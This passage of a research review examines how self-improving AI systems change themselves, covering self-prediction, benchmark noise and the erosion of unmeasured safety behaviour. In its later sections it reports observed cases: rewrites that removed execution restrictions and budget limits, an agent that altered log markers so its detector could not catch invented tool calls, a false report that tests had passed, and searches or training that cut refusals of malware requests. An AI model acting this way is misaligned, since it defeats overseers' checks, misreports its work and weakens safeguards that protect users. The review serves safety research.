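| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
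| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself | The exact test questions | 0.35 |

At every level of information, another predictor did at least as well as the model predicting itself. The average measured behaviour of other models alone gave a correlation of 0.53. The models' self-predictions seem to rest on a reasonably good general theory of how AI assistants behave.

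These averages combine tasks that differ greatly in how much self-knowledge could help. Models mostly find the same subjects hard, so a general theory of models is nearly enough to predict their test results. They differ far more in how they follow rules during long tasks, so self-knowledge would be most useful there. Self-prediction was also weak on these tasks, but the models saw only the start of each one, so part of the failure may come from the difficulty of foreseeing a long interaction.

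Some self-knowledge may remain. After Blandfort and Pawar removed everything that other models' behaviour could predict, the self-predictions based on exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behaviour. They do not count this as self-knowledge, since a better general reading of the questions could produce it.

The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was a lower estimate of harmful behaviour. When they had only a description of the situation, they put their own rates about 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general. In the pushback example, Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in, whatever the subject. More capable models were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the data could not rule out a small improvement.

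Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models, each on records of its own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the kind of behaviour they had trained on, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. A system that keeps modifying itself would have this problem after every update.

### Can a model predict what a change will do to it?

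A redesign depends on forecasts, but very few studies ask a model to forecast the effect of a change to itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) comes close. It trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would alter their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, and the skill carried over to a different kind of test, in which the prompt contained a planted hint. The paper does not claim that the models used introspection.

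A more direct test concerns changes to a model's weights. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether training a given model on a given dataset would clearly increase the rate of a given misbehaviour, such as flattery, deception or reward hacking. They trained the models and measured the results with multiple-choice questions. They scored each forecaster by AUROC, the chance that it assigns a higher probability to a case where the problem appeared than to one where it did not. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

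Models that forecast changes to themselves scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. The 17 leading models Chen and colleagues tried as outside forecasters scored from 0.48 to 0.65. As Chen and colleagues point out, this isn't a clean comparison, because the self-forecasting models were weaker than the outside forecasters and may be worse at forecasting anything. A cleaner test would have each model forecast changes both to itself and to an equally capable model.

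The forecaster that Chen and colleagues built did much better, scoring 0.801. An AI auditor reads samples of the training data and writes a report, which a second step uses to rate how strongly and how broadly the data encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combines these ratings with how often this problem has appeared in earlier training runs and how often the model already shows it. Most of the useful information came from the data. The model's present rate of misbehaviour scored only 0.410 on its own. Even knowing a present tendency exactly was therefore a poor guide to how training would change it, perhaps because a model has less room to get worse if it already misbehaves often.

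The results apply to small training runs of about 1,000 examples each, and multiple-choice answers are only a rough measure of how a model behaves in practice.

Forecasts of code changes are further along. Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, added a forecaster to the Hyperagents system. It is a program that gives a language model the parent agent, its task results, the archive and a proposed edit, and asks it to predict how the edited agent will do on each task. The system asks for one revision of the edit if

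$$\hat{y} - b < y_{\text{parent}}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the new agent's predicted score, $b$ is the forecaster's typical past overestimate, and $y_{\text{parent}}$ is the parent's measured score. If the parent solves 30% of its tasks, and the forecaster predicts 33% for the new agent but usually overestimates by five points, the corrected forecast is 28% and the edit goes back for revision.

The task-by-task forecasts give the editor something specific to fix. For example, a wrong answer and a missing answer both score zero but need different repairs. Every five generations, the system also rewrites the forecaster using its past errors. The new version replaces the old one only if it predicts the next five results better.

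In five runs on the Polyglot coding exercises, the final agents produced with forecasts beat the starting agent by a median of 13.25 percentage points on held-out tasks, compared with 5.42 for Hyperagents without forecasts. Forecasts use part of the budget, but with equal budgets the best score so far, averaged over the search, was still 10.9% higher with them. Revising every edit helped less without a forecast than with one.

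This is good evidence that predicting before testing helps. But the forecaster learned from the results of tests, and its rewritten versions beat the current one in only 19 of 28 comparisons. Xie and colleagues therefore still test every new agent, whatever the forecast. The forecaster also doesn't need to be the system it forecasts. In the coding runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the predictions while o3-mini did the tasks. A forecaster that had learned from paper review and robotics also helped new agents grade mathematics. Their median accuracy on held-out tasks was four points higher than with an untrained forecaster, so the trained one had evidently learned about changing agents in general.

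### Self-knowledge from the outside

A model can examine its internal states without introspection by using the tools of interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model access to its own weights and activations through a Python session. The model could edit its weights directly but could not train itself. It could also run paired tests, comparing the original and edited versions on the same mathematics problems with the same random seeds.

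In one session, 80.5% of the model's answers ran out of space, while 96% of those it finished were correct. From these figures, the model concluded that it reasoned well but failed to stop in time. It then compared its activations during finished and unfinished answers, found a clear difference in layer 56 of 64, and edited the weights to reduce the difference. The edit made the model worse. In one paired test, it made one wrong answer right and six right answers wrong.

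After several more failures, the model moved to a much earlier layer, where it made a smaller change:

$$W' = W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

The vector $u$ is the direction in which unfinished answers differ from finished ones, and $W$ is one of layer 8's two output matrices. The formula removes 5% of $W$'s output in that direction. The model made this edit to both matrices. All three paired tests favoured it, and accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

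Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions with an extra check on problems that the model could not otherwise use. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions. The best of the other three edits raised accuracy by 6.6 points by increasing one setting uniformly across many layers.

The activations in layer 56 did differ, but it was a mistake to assume that removing the difference would remove the problem. The model also found a fault but repaired it imperfectly when Fan and colleagues overwrote part of one matrix in a copy of the model with noise and asked the intact model to repair the copy. Its first guess was that the damage was in the earliest layers. It then measured the copy's matrices one by one and found the damaged one, which contained a weight 1,397 times the typical size. But its repair also altered 19 healthy matrices. The repaired copy solved 33.0% of new problems, up from zero,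 whereas repairing only the damaged matrix would have brought it to 55.0%, close to the original's 58.5%.

A paired test also helps little if the system ignores the result. A smaller, nine-billion-parameter model in the same family submitted an edit that its own tests did not support, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero. An outer loop that rejects failed edits would have prevented this.

None of this required introspection, because a second model with the same numbers could have done the same analysis. The method's main advantage as a check on self-change is that people, or an unmodified copy of the system, can examine the new version without relying on what it says about itself. Some researchers are also trying to use internal measurements before a change. Chen and colleagues cite two projects that use a model's activations to predict which behaviours further training will produce.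 Such methods need access to the weights or activations, which the companies behind most leading models do not give to outsiders.

### Comparing their errors

Testing is most useful when a confident forecast is wrong. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, giving the agent a more precise editing tool was a sound idea, and an agent could have thought of it by noticing how often it had to rewrite a whole file to change one line. But agents can build such a tool in many ways, and Zhang and colleagues report that different versions led to very different performance, even though the reason for wanting the tool was equally good in every case. Reading the code carefully might reveal some of the bad versions in advance, but benchmark scores made it possible to compare them without knowing what was wrong.

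Testing covers only the behavior that the tasks exercise. Suppose an agent retrains itself on its fastest solutions and, as a side effect, becomes less willing to ask before it deletes a user's files. If no task involves deleting files, its score stays the same, however many more tests are run on those tasks. A model with good introspection might detect the change in its attitude and report it.

However, the report would have to come from the system that had changed, and a model's behavior can change before it can describe the change accurately. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers trained models to make choices according to the preferences of invented characters, but never trained them to describe those preferences. Early in training, a 32-billion-parameter model already made most of the right choices but did not describe its preferences faithfully. Later, its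 performance had risen only modestly, to 0.92, while the faithfulness of its reports had jumped to 0.83. Accurate self-description can therefore develop without direct training, but for a time the model acted on its new preferences without being able to describe them properly, and a self-improving system that asked for a report at that point would get a misleading one.

Errors in introspection also tend to favour the change. Models understate their own harmful behaviour, so a system that had become more harmful would probably describe itself as better than it is. Lindsey adds that better introspection might make a model more capable of deception. Tests also have many errors, but those errors do not depend on how the candidate describes itself.

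This makes a report of trouble far more informative than a report that all is well. Suppose a model notices one harmful change in five and never raises a false alarm, roughly as Opus 4.1 did with injected concepts. If half of all edits were harmful, any edit the model flagged would certainly be harmful, but the chance that an unflagged edit was harmful would fall only from 50% to about 44%. It would make sense to ask a changed system about itself and investigate any problem it reports, but not to accept the change just because it reports none.

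Interpretability tools don't rely on a model's unreliable reports about itself, but someone still has to know what to look for and what a difference means. For now, the case for using tests as the final measure of performance is strong. Forecasts and internal measurements are more useful for choosing what to test and for investigating changes that the test tasks don't cover.

| Guide | Cost | What it can detect | How it fails |
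|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | High: about $350 for 60 SWE-bench tasks in the Darwin Gödel Machine | Effects on the measured tasks, including ones that nobody predicted | Lucky scores on small tests; no sign of changes that the tasks do not exercise |
| Introspection | Very low: a question to the model | In principle, a changed state or aim that no task reveals | Misses most changes, repeats general beliefs about AI, understates harm, and may itself be altered by the change |
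| Interpretability tools | Moderate: access to the weights, and a few hours on one GPU for each of Fan and colleagues' most successful sessions | Differences inside the model, and sometimes the exact place of a fault | A real difference may not be the cause, and a correct diagnosis can still lead to a poor repair |

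## What can a benchmark score fail to show?

Testing is the best guide current systems have for changing themselves, but a candidate can earn a high score without being a better agent. The candidate may have been lucky, the benchmark may grade answers wrongly, or the candidate may have become worse in some way that no task tests. Adding more tasks of the same kind reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct bad grading or reveal what the tasks leave out.

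### Lucky scores

Suppose a search produces 80 candidates, and every one of them can solve exactly half of all tasks. The evaluator runs each candidate on 60 independent tasks. The standard error, which is the typical gap between a candidate's score and its true success rate, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{60}} \approx 0.065$$

or about 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 80 such scores is on average about 2.4 standard errors too high, so the apparent winner will seem to solve about 66% of tasks, 16 points more than it really can. With 200 tasks per candidate, the error falls to about nine points. Reducing it to two points would take about 3,700 tasks per candidate, more than seven times as many as SWE-bench Verified contains. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's price of about $350 for 60 tasks, testing a single candidate that thoroughly would cost almost as much as the whole search did.

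The Darwin Gödel Machine also ran for 80 iterations, but its scores were probably less inflated than this. Only about half of its SWE-bench children could still edit code, some of those that could were actually better than their siblings, and tasks that an agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails add little noise. The most promising agents were also tested on 200 tasks, but these included the 60 used to select them. If luck adds 16 points to the score on those 60, it still adds about five points to the score on all 200.

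Animal breeders have long dealt with the same problem. A cow with a record milk yield may have good genes, but she may also have had a good year, and her daughters inherit only the genes. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, apply the breeders' equation to self-improving systems:

$$R = h^2 S, \qquad h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

Here $S$ is how far the winner's score lies above the average of its siblings, and $R$ is how much better it really is, on average. The siblings' true scores have a standard deviation of $s$, and the noise in their measured scores has a standard deviation of $e$. If $s$ is 3 points and $e$ is 6.5, then $h^2$ is about 0.18, so a candidate that scores ten points above its siblings is, on average, really less than two points better.

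The error is larger when most edits do harm. Suppose an edit lowers an agent's true success rate by 6.5 points, and the measured change has a standard error of 6.5 points. The edit will look like an improvement about one time in six. When it does, the measured change is about ten points too high on average, so the search records an average gain of more than three points for a harmful edit.

Hu and Tang tested how much this matters in practice. In their loops, a Qwen language model writes four new versions of its own instructions at each step, and the loop keeps the best one if it beats the current version. They compared the scores that guided the search with accuracy on 600 held-out items. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions were real improvements, depending on the model and the task. In a study they had planned in advance, the final instructions' score was 13 to 20 points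 too high when the loop tested on 16 items, and one to five points too high when it tested on 256.

Some of the reported progress did not exist. When a newer Qwen model started from instructions that were already good, the average reported gains in the planned 16-item runs were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and did not change on the other.

An inflated score doesn't always mean the search has chosen badly. On school mathematics, using 256 test items rather than 16 made no clear difference to the real gain. On a question-classification task, however, the smaller of two models gained 24.2 points with 256 items and only 13.7 with 16, so better measurement led to better instructions. A candidate that scores well by luck may also cause the loop to reject real improvements, because later candidates have to beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang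 found signs of this but did not isolate the cause, and none of the stricter acceptance rules they tried improved whole runs.

Their loops rewrote only instructions and used models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to coding agents. The statistical problem still applies, and it may explain some of the EvoTrace runs in which public scores rose while private results fell.

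### Faulty tasks

Adding tasks to a benchmark reduces random error in the score, but not error caused by faults in the tasks themselves. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the benchmark that the Darwin Gödel Machine and several of its successors used. OpenAI selected the 138 of 500 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

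In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter from the project's release notes.

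The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so an agent without inside knowledge would struggle to score above 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which later guided the scored searches in the ELITE comparison. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a further OpenAI audit, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also broken, and OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

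A broken task that every candidate fails does little harm to a search, because it wastes money and lowers all the scores but doesn't change the ranking. Tasks do more harm when they separate candidates for the wrong reason. Suppose an edit tells an agent to consider how later versions of a project dealt with the problem. On SWE-bench Verified, this might raise the score by helping the model recall fixes it has seen, but it would be useless on new code.

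Tests that accept incomplete work are also dangerous because they favour agents that stop too early. OpenAI's human reviewers named such tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, while its automated review found them in 4.1%.

Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified for the Darwin Gödel Machine because they believed all its tasks were solvable. The audit contradicts this, but it does not account for the rise from 20% to 50%. OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model often failed, so an agent at 50% still had plenty of sound problems to learn from. The language model and what it had memorized of the benchmark were also the same at the start and end of the search, and the final agent did better on Polyglot too.

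### What happens to a trait that nobody measures

A benchmark can have perfect tasks and unlimited runs and still have a blind spot, as in the earlier example of an agent that becomes less willing to ask before it deletes files. The outer loop cannot see such a trait, but the trait can still change during the search. Let $v$ be the percentage of occasions on which an agent asks before deleting. Each candidate differs from its parent in performance and also in $v$. Assume that the changes in $v$ average zero and have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and that the correlation between $v$ and the measured score among siblings is $\rho$. A candidate whose score is $z$ standard deviations above average will then have a $v$ that is, on average, $\rho\sigma z$ above its siblings' average. If the outer loop always keeps the top scorer, and top scorers are on average $i$ standard deviations above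 their siblings, then $v$ shifts in each generation by

$$\Delta v = i\,\rho\,\sigma$$

Breeders call $i$ the selection intensity, and it is 1.54 for the best of ten candidates. In the table, $\sigma$ is five percentage points. The last column gives the standard deviation of the results if many people ran the same search.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Average shift per generation | Average shift after 20 generations | Spread after 20 generations |
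|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −1.5 | −31 | 22 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| +0.2 | +1.5 | +31 | 22 |

A correlation of −0.2 is weak, with $v$ accounting for only 4% of the variation in scores. After one generation, the effect would be hard to notice, and $v$ would still rise in more than a third of searches. But the average loss in $v$ grows in proportion to the number of generations, while the random spread grows only with the square root of that number, because random changes partly cancel out. The average loss exceeds the random spread after about 11 generations. After 20, $v$ would have fallen in more than nine searches in ten.

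With no correlation, the average of $v$ across searches doesn't change, but a single search can still lower it. About one search in six would end with $v$ more than 22 points below its starting value. An agent that used to ask 90% of the time would then ask less than 68% of the time, and its scores would not show the change.

### Drift, trade-offs and reward hacking

Biologists call changes drift when they spread by chance because selection neither favours nor opposes them. A trait of a self-improving system can drift if edits can alter it and the score hardly depends on it. For example, a rewritten prompt might improve the agent's planning but also drop a sentence about asking permission, without anyone intending it. The theoretical paper *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) likewise proves that an agent unaware that it can modify itself may do so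 by accident and perform badly.

A trade-off occurs when good behaviour lowers the score. Asking for permission takes a step, so an agent that never asks may finish more tasks before it reaches a step limit. On a benchmark where asking never prevents harm, $\rho$ is then negative. The gain in performance is real and will show up in a fair test.

*Masked Erosion* separates drift from trade-offs by experiment. So, Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, gave agents four overlapping written safeguards, for instance against logging in with another user's password. In most of their 411 loops, each generation proposed deleting one safeguard, and an acceptance rule compared the agent's results with and without it. If the rule simply keeps whichever version solves more tasks, its chance of accepting the deletion is roughly

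$$P(\text{accept}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{g\sqrt{n}}{d}\right)$$

where $g$ is the true gain in task success from deleting the safeguard, $n$ is the number of tasks, and $d$ is the standard deviation of the difference on a single task. $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

If a deletion has no effect on task success, $g$ is zero and the rule accepts it about half the time, however many tasks there are. The rate is a little lower when ties are possible, because the rule then keeps the old version. If a deletion does raise success, the rule is more likely to accept it with more tasks. For example, with a gain of five points and a $d$ of 0.4, the chance of acceptance is 79% with 40 tasks and over 99% with 400.

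A stricter rule that requires a statistically significant gain should therefore stop most drift but not trade-offs, and the experiments are consistent with this. In one environment, where the safeguards made almost no difference to task success, the simple rule accepted 48% of the proposed deletions and the strict rule accepted 4%. Five of six loops with the simple rule ended with an agent that no longer had adequate protection, compared with none of six with the strict rule.

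In a second environment, a tight step limit meant that the safeguards lowered task success. One model solved every ordinary task without them and only 30% with all four. Seven of that model's 12 loops with the strict rule lost their protection. The researchers also ran loops in which they controlled how much one safeguard lowered task success. When it did so by 15 points, all six loops that tested on 20 tasks kept their protection, while the more accurate test on 40 tasks led all six loops that used it to lose theirs.

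The formula for $\Delta v$ explains why. Noise in the scores weakens the correlation between $v$ and the score. If $h^2$ is 0.18, as in the earlier example, a correlation of −0.2 with the measured score corresponds to a correlation of about −0.48 with true performance. A perfect test of performance would therefore raise the loss from 1.5 to 3.7 points per generation.

The deletions in these loops were planted, so the loops test how an acceptance rule responds to a bad proposal but don't measure how often a language model would make one. An agent can also become less careful without anyone deleting a safeguard. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examines agents that reuse records of earlier tasks. Even harmless records can make such an agent act in a sensitive situation when it should hold back, because the records emphasize taking action.

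Reward hacking differs from a trade-off because the measured gain is false. It becomes more likely as the search grows. If one candidate in 50 exploits a particular loophole, a search with 80 candidates has about an 80% chance of including one that does. If the loophole adds ten points and real improvements typically add three, that candidate will probably win.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when people turn it into a target. A benchmark score may be a good guide to ability among ordinary agents, but among the few with the highest scores, more of the difference comes from things other than ability, such as luck, remembered answers or loopholes. The problem is mildest when luck is the only such factor, because the top scorer is usually still a reasonable choice.

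| | What it requires | Is the measured gain real? | Effect of adding similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Edits that change the trait, and a score that barely depends on it | It can be | Helps reject useless edits, but not the side effects of useful ones |
| Trade-off | Good behaviour that costs points, and no task that rewards it | Yes | Makes the loss faster and more certain |
| Reward hacking | An error in the evaluator that candidates can exploit | No | Confirms the false gain |

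### Might better agents also behave better?

The correlation could also be positive. An agent that reads instructions carefully, checks its work and avoids breaking things will probably solve more tasks and be safer. If $\rho$ were +0.2, an agent would gain 31 points of good behaviour over 20 generations, even if nobody measured that behaviour. More accurate performance tests would then make agents safer, and searching would be better for safety than leaving the agent alone.

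Some evidence supports this view. In three other test environments, So and colleagues found that strong models avoided the harms the researchers looked for, though weaker models can be much less reliable. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced, but warned that a benchmark that leaves out safety could let misaligned behaviour grow over generations.

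However, a comparison between models doesn't show how ability and safety are related among the candidates in a search. Strong models may behave well because their developers trained them for both. The candidates in a search usually share one language model and differ only in their scaffolds, so the correlation among them could be quite different. Three runs of the prompt optimizer GEPA on the password task are better evidence, because GEPA wrote its own edits and scored them only on task success. It kept three of the 13 edits that made the password rules stricter and neither of the two that relaxed them. This is mildly encouraging, but GEPA kept edits of all kinds at about the same rate, so it may not have been selecting for strictness.

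The correlation may also change during a search. Early edits tend to fix clumsy tools, which should help with almost everything. Once those are fixed, skipping checks may be one of the few ways left to gain points. If $\rho$ were +0.2 for ten generations and −0.2 for the next ten, the agent would end up where it began. The good results from the first half would also give people false confidence in the second.

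Researchers could estimate $\rho$ by measuring the trait and the score in many candidates. To distinguish a correlation of 0.2 from zero, they would need at least 100 candidates, more than the Darwin Gödel Machine produced in a whole run. They would also have to know which trait to measure, and the sign of $\rho$ may differ between traits.

### Losing the ability to learn from correction

A benchmark score may not measure an agent's ability to learn from later feedback. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes a "utility–learning tension", in which an edit can raise the measure an agent uses to judge itself while weakening the conditions that allow it to learn.

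One of their examples is a program that sorts numbers into two classes according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative. The program is allowed to raise the polynomial's degree whenever that improves its results on the data it has. A higher degree never fits the data worse, so each step can look sensible. But a polynomial of degree 99 can fit any labelling of 100 different numbers, even labels chosen by coin toss. At that degree, a perfect score on 100 examples is no evidence that the program will do well on new ones.

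Wang, Dorchen and Jin measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. They prove that an agent keeps its guarantee of being able to learn, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the set of all predictors it could reach by modifying itself has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because all the versions together can still have an infinite VC dimension.

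*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the argument to safety. Human feedback and safety training work only if the agent can still learn from them. An agent could change itself in ways that make later correction less effective while keeping its short-term performance, so a benchmark of present performance would not show the loss.

The theorem is a worst-case result, though. It assumes that examples come independently from a source that never changes, and Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that modern neural networks often generalize far better than worst-case theory predicts. Their proof that an agent can push itself beyond the limit also assumes that its utility directly rewards extra flexibility. The theorem therefore shows that the conflict is possible, but not that it occurs in present systems. The risk is probably small for systems with a frozen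 language model and a fixed outer loop, but it would be greater for an agent that retrains its own weights or changes its rules for accepting edits.

### Where the formula is too simple

The 20-generation example overstates the danger for short searches. An agent inherits changes only from its direct ancestors, and in EvoTrace's runs that line was typically four to six edits long. After five generations, a correlation of −0.2 would lead to a drop of about eight points, with a spread of 11. Sometimes picking weaker parents from an archive also applies less selection than always taking the best of ten. If the language model is frozen, much of the agent's character stays the same, which keeps $\sigma$ small.

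Other simplifications make the danger look too small. The formula assumes that edits are as likely to improve $v$ as to damage it. If people have already tuned a safeguard carefully, most accidental changes will probably make it worse. Let $m$ be the average change that an edit makes to $v$ before any selection. The shift per generation then becomes

$$\Delta v = m + i\,\rho\,\sigma$$

An $m$ of only −0.5 points would add up to a ten-point loss over 20 generations, even with no correlation. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) makes a stronger claim. It treats safety as a highly ordered state and argues that a society of self-evolving agents with no outside input will inevitably lose information about its safety constraints. That conclusion depends on complete isolation, and a proposer that understands why a safeguard exists need not damage it at random.

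The changes may also be far less regular than a normal distribution suggests. Hu and Tang found occasional catastrophic rewrites among many small changes, and one such rewrite could do more harm than 20 generations of gradual decline.

Finally, when safeguards overlap, an agent can lose several before its behaviour changes, so a safety score may not reveal the loss. In one loop from *Masked Erosion*, the acceptance rule checked directly for password misuse and still allowed three safeguard deletions in a row. The final agent misused passwords in only 2.5% of runs with the language model it had been developed on, but in 57.5% with a weaker model.

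## What unwanted changes have been observed in self-improving systems?

Since 2023, researchers have recorded self-improving systems that dropped restrictions, fooled their evaluators or refused fewer harmful requests. In some cases, a search kept the change because it scored well. In others, the change came from retraining the model or adding text to its prompt, without a search to compare candidates.

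An agent that stops refusing harmful requests has changed its behaviour, but it may not have a new goal. Better evidence of a new goal would be an agent that pursued it in different situations and by different means, even when doing so lowered its score. None of the experiments below tested for this, so they mostly show changes in behaviour.

### Lost restrictions in the Self-Taught Optimizer

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), in which a language model rewrites the program that improves other programs, provided some of the earliest figures on unwanted changes. Zelikman and colleagues added an option that restricted what generated code could do when it ran. They had GPT-4 write 10,000 independent rewrites of the original improver and searched each for two phrases that suggest unrestricted execution. They found at least one of the phrases in 0.42% of the rewrites. When a comment beside the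 option told the model not to change it, the rate was 0.46%. The difference could easily be chance, but the warning clearly didn't eliminate such rewrites. GPT-3.5's rates were lower, at 0.12% without the warning and 0.17% with it.

The figures measure how often the model proposes such an edit. No search selected these programs, and an outer loop might keep such edits more or less often than others. Even so, if GPT-4's rate held over 80 edits, a search would have about a 29% chance of producing at least one that removes the restriction. The programs' comments typically gave efficiency as the reason for removing it. Zelikman and colleagues found no mention of anything malicious in the model's plans, and they call a model's "intent" ill-defined. The rewrites show no sign of a changed aim, since they all came from the same unchanged model.

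Selection played a part in STOP's programs exceeding their budget limits. These limits capped how often a program could call the language model and the scoring function, but at first the researchers did not strictly enforce them. Most programs initially stayed within the limits, but those that exceeded them scored higher, so the improver selected them. This resembles a trade-off between performance and respecting the limits.

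The model also removed other limits, even though the score did not reward it for doing so. When the limits were written into the improver's own code, the model often left them out of its rewrites "for simplification". At least one proposed program also tried to create a new connection to the language model with a larger allowance.

A third problem came from a mistake in the evaluator. For the parity puzzle, it divided the number of correct predictions by the number of test strings. Some generated code could return its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the evaluator then reported an "accuracy" of over 1000% instead of an error. The numerical library probably compared every prediction with every label. With 30 test strings, that would be 900 comparisons. About half would match by chance, and 450 matches divided by 30 gives 1500%. The effect is reward hacking, although it looks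 accidental. A search that relied on this score would rank the faulty program above any correctly scored one, because a correctly calculated accuracy can't exceed 100%.

### An agent that defeated its detector

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which creates new coding agents by modifying ones from an archive, produced a similar case, this time despite an explicit instruction. With very long inputs, its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search of 150 iterations to fix this.

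Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. The agent's code put special markers in its log whenever it really used a tool, so if the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for having no imitations and, only if it had none, up to one more for using tools in all its model calls. The final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0.

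The best agent that did not cheat scored 1.67. Its ancestors had first improved the records of tool use and then tried several remedies, such as deleting a false report from the text when no tool had run. Another agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two edits. Its final edit replaced the markers that the detector relied on with a different log format, although its instructions said not to change the markers. The detector could then no longer find invented tool calls, but the model could still produce them.

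Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detection code from the agents during self-modification. They report that such hacking was more frequent when agents could see the code, but they don't say by how much. The winning edit isn't evidence of a new aim, and it may not have been a deliberate attempt to cheat, since its comments describe it as a more structured way to record tool use. It still received the highest score in the run, even though it changed what the detector could pick up without fixing the behaviour the detector was supposed to measure.

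The researchers caught this by looking at the code. They also monitored the agents' scores and code changes, so Zhang and colleagues' report that they found no harmful or malicious behaviour is reasonable evidence against openly harmful edits. It is much weaker evidence against side effects, because an edit that looks harmless can still make an agent refuse fewer dangerous requests.

### A search that reduced refusals

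Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured unwanted side effects in agents that change their workflow, weights, memory or tools. *Your Agent May Misevolve* calls self-improvement that leads to unintended harm "misevolution".

Shao and colleagues' workflow experiment is the closest to the systems in this report. They used AFlow, a program that searches for better sequences of model calls. AFlow started with a single call to the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and ran for 20 iterations on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They then tested the best-performing workflow on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests to write malicious software. The original workflow had refused 36.3% of these requests, and the new one refused 5.6%. The rate of successful harmful answers rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

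The new workflow simply makes three independent attempts and then has a model produce a final answer from them. On ordinary programming tasks, this is a sensible way to get better code. On harmful requests, the last step tended to prefer a more detailed program, even if it was more dangerous. Suppose that it also prefers any program to a refusal. The workflow will then refuse only if all three attempts do. If each attempt independently refuses 36.3% of the time, the chance of this is

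$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

or 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. This is only a rough check, since three attempts at the same request are likely to agree more often than independent ones would. But it shows how an agent can lose most of its refusals even though its model refuses just as often on each call.

This is the clearest case here of a search for better performance making an agent less safe. The added step improved coding, so it would still have passed a more accurate coding test. The model's weights stayed the same and nothing in the new workflow mentions harm, so there is no reason to think the agent's aims changed. But this was only one search, and others might find workflows without this effect. The best Darwin Gödel Machine agent evolved a similar step, so it would be worth testing how that step affects refusals.

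### Retraining on harmless tasks

A self-improving system can also lose safety behaviour when it updates its own weights. In Absolute Zero, one model invents coding tasks and solves them. Python checks the solutions, and training rewards the model for correct ones. Shao and colleagues compared four models before and after this training. The first three result columns give the percentage of safe answers to harmful requests on three tests, and the last gives the percentage of RedCode-Gen requests that the model refused.

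| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 results got worse, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The training data contained no explicitly harmful material. In separate 200-step training runs, Shao and colleagues tested the models every ten steps and saw safety decline gradually.

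Even before self-improvement, the two Coder models refused only about a third of the requests for malicious software, so these results may be weak evidence about models with thorough safety training. They also don't show that the problem was self-improvement rather than training in general. Shao and colleagues cite research suggesting that safety training is often superficial and easily eroded, so the same amount of training on coding tasks written by people might have had the same effect.

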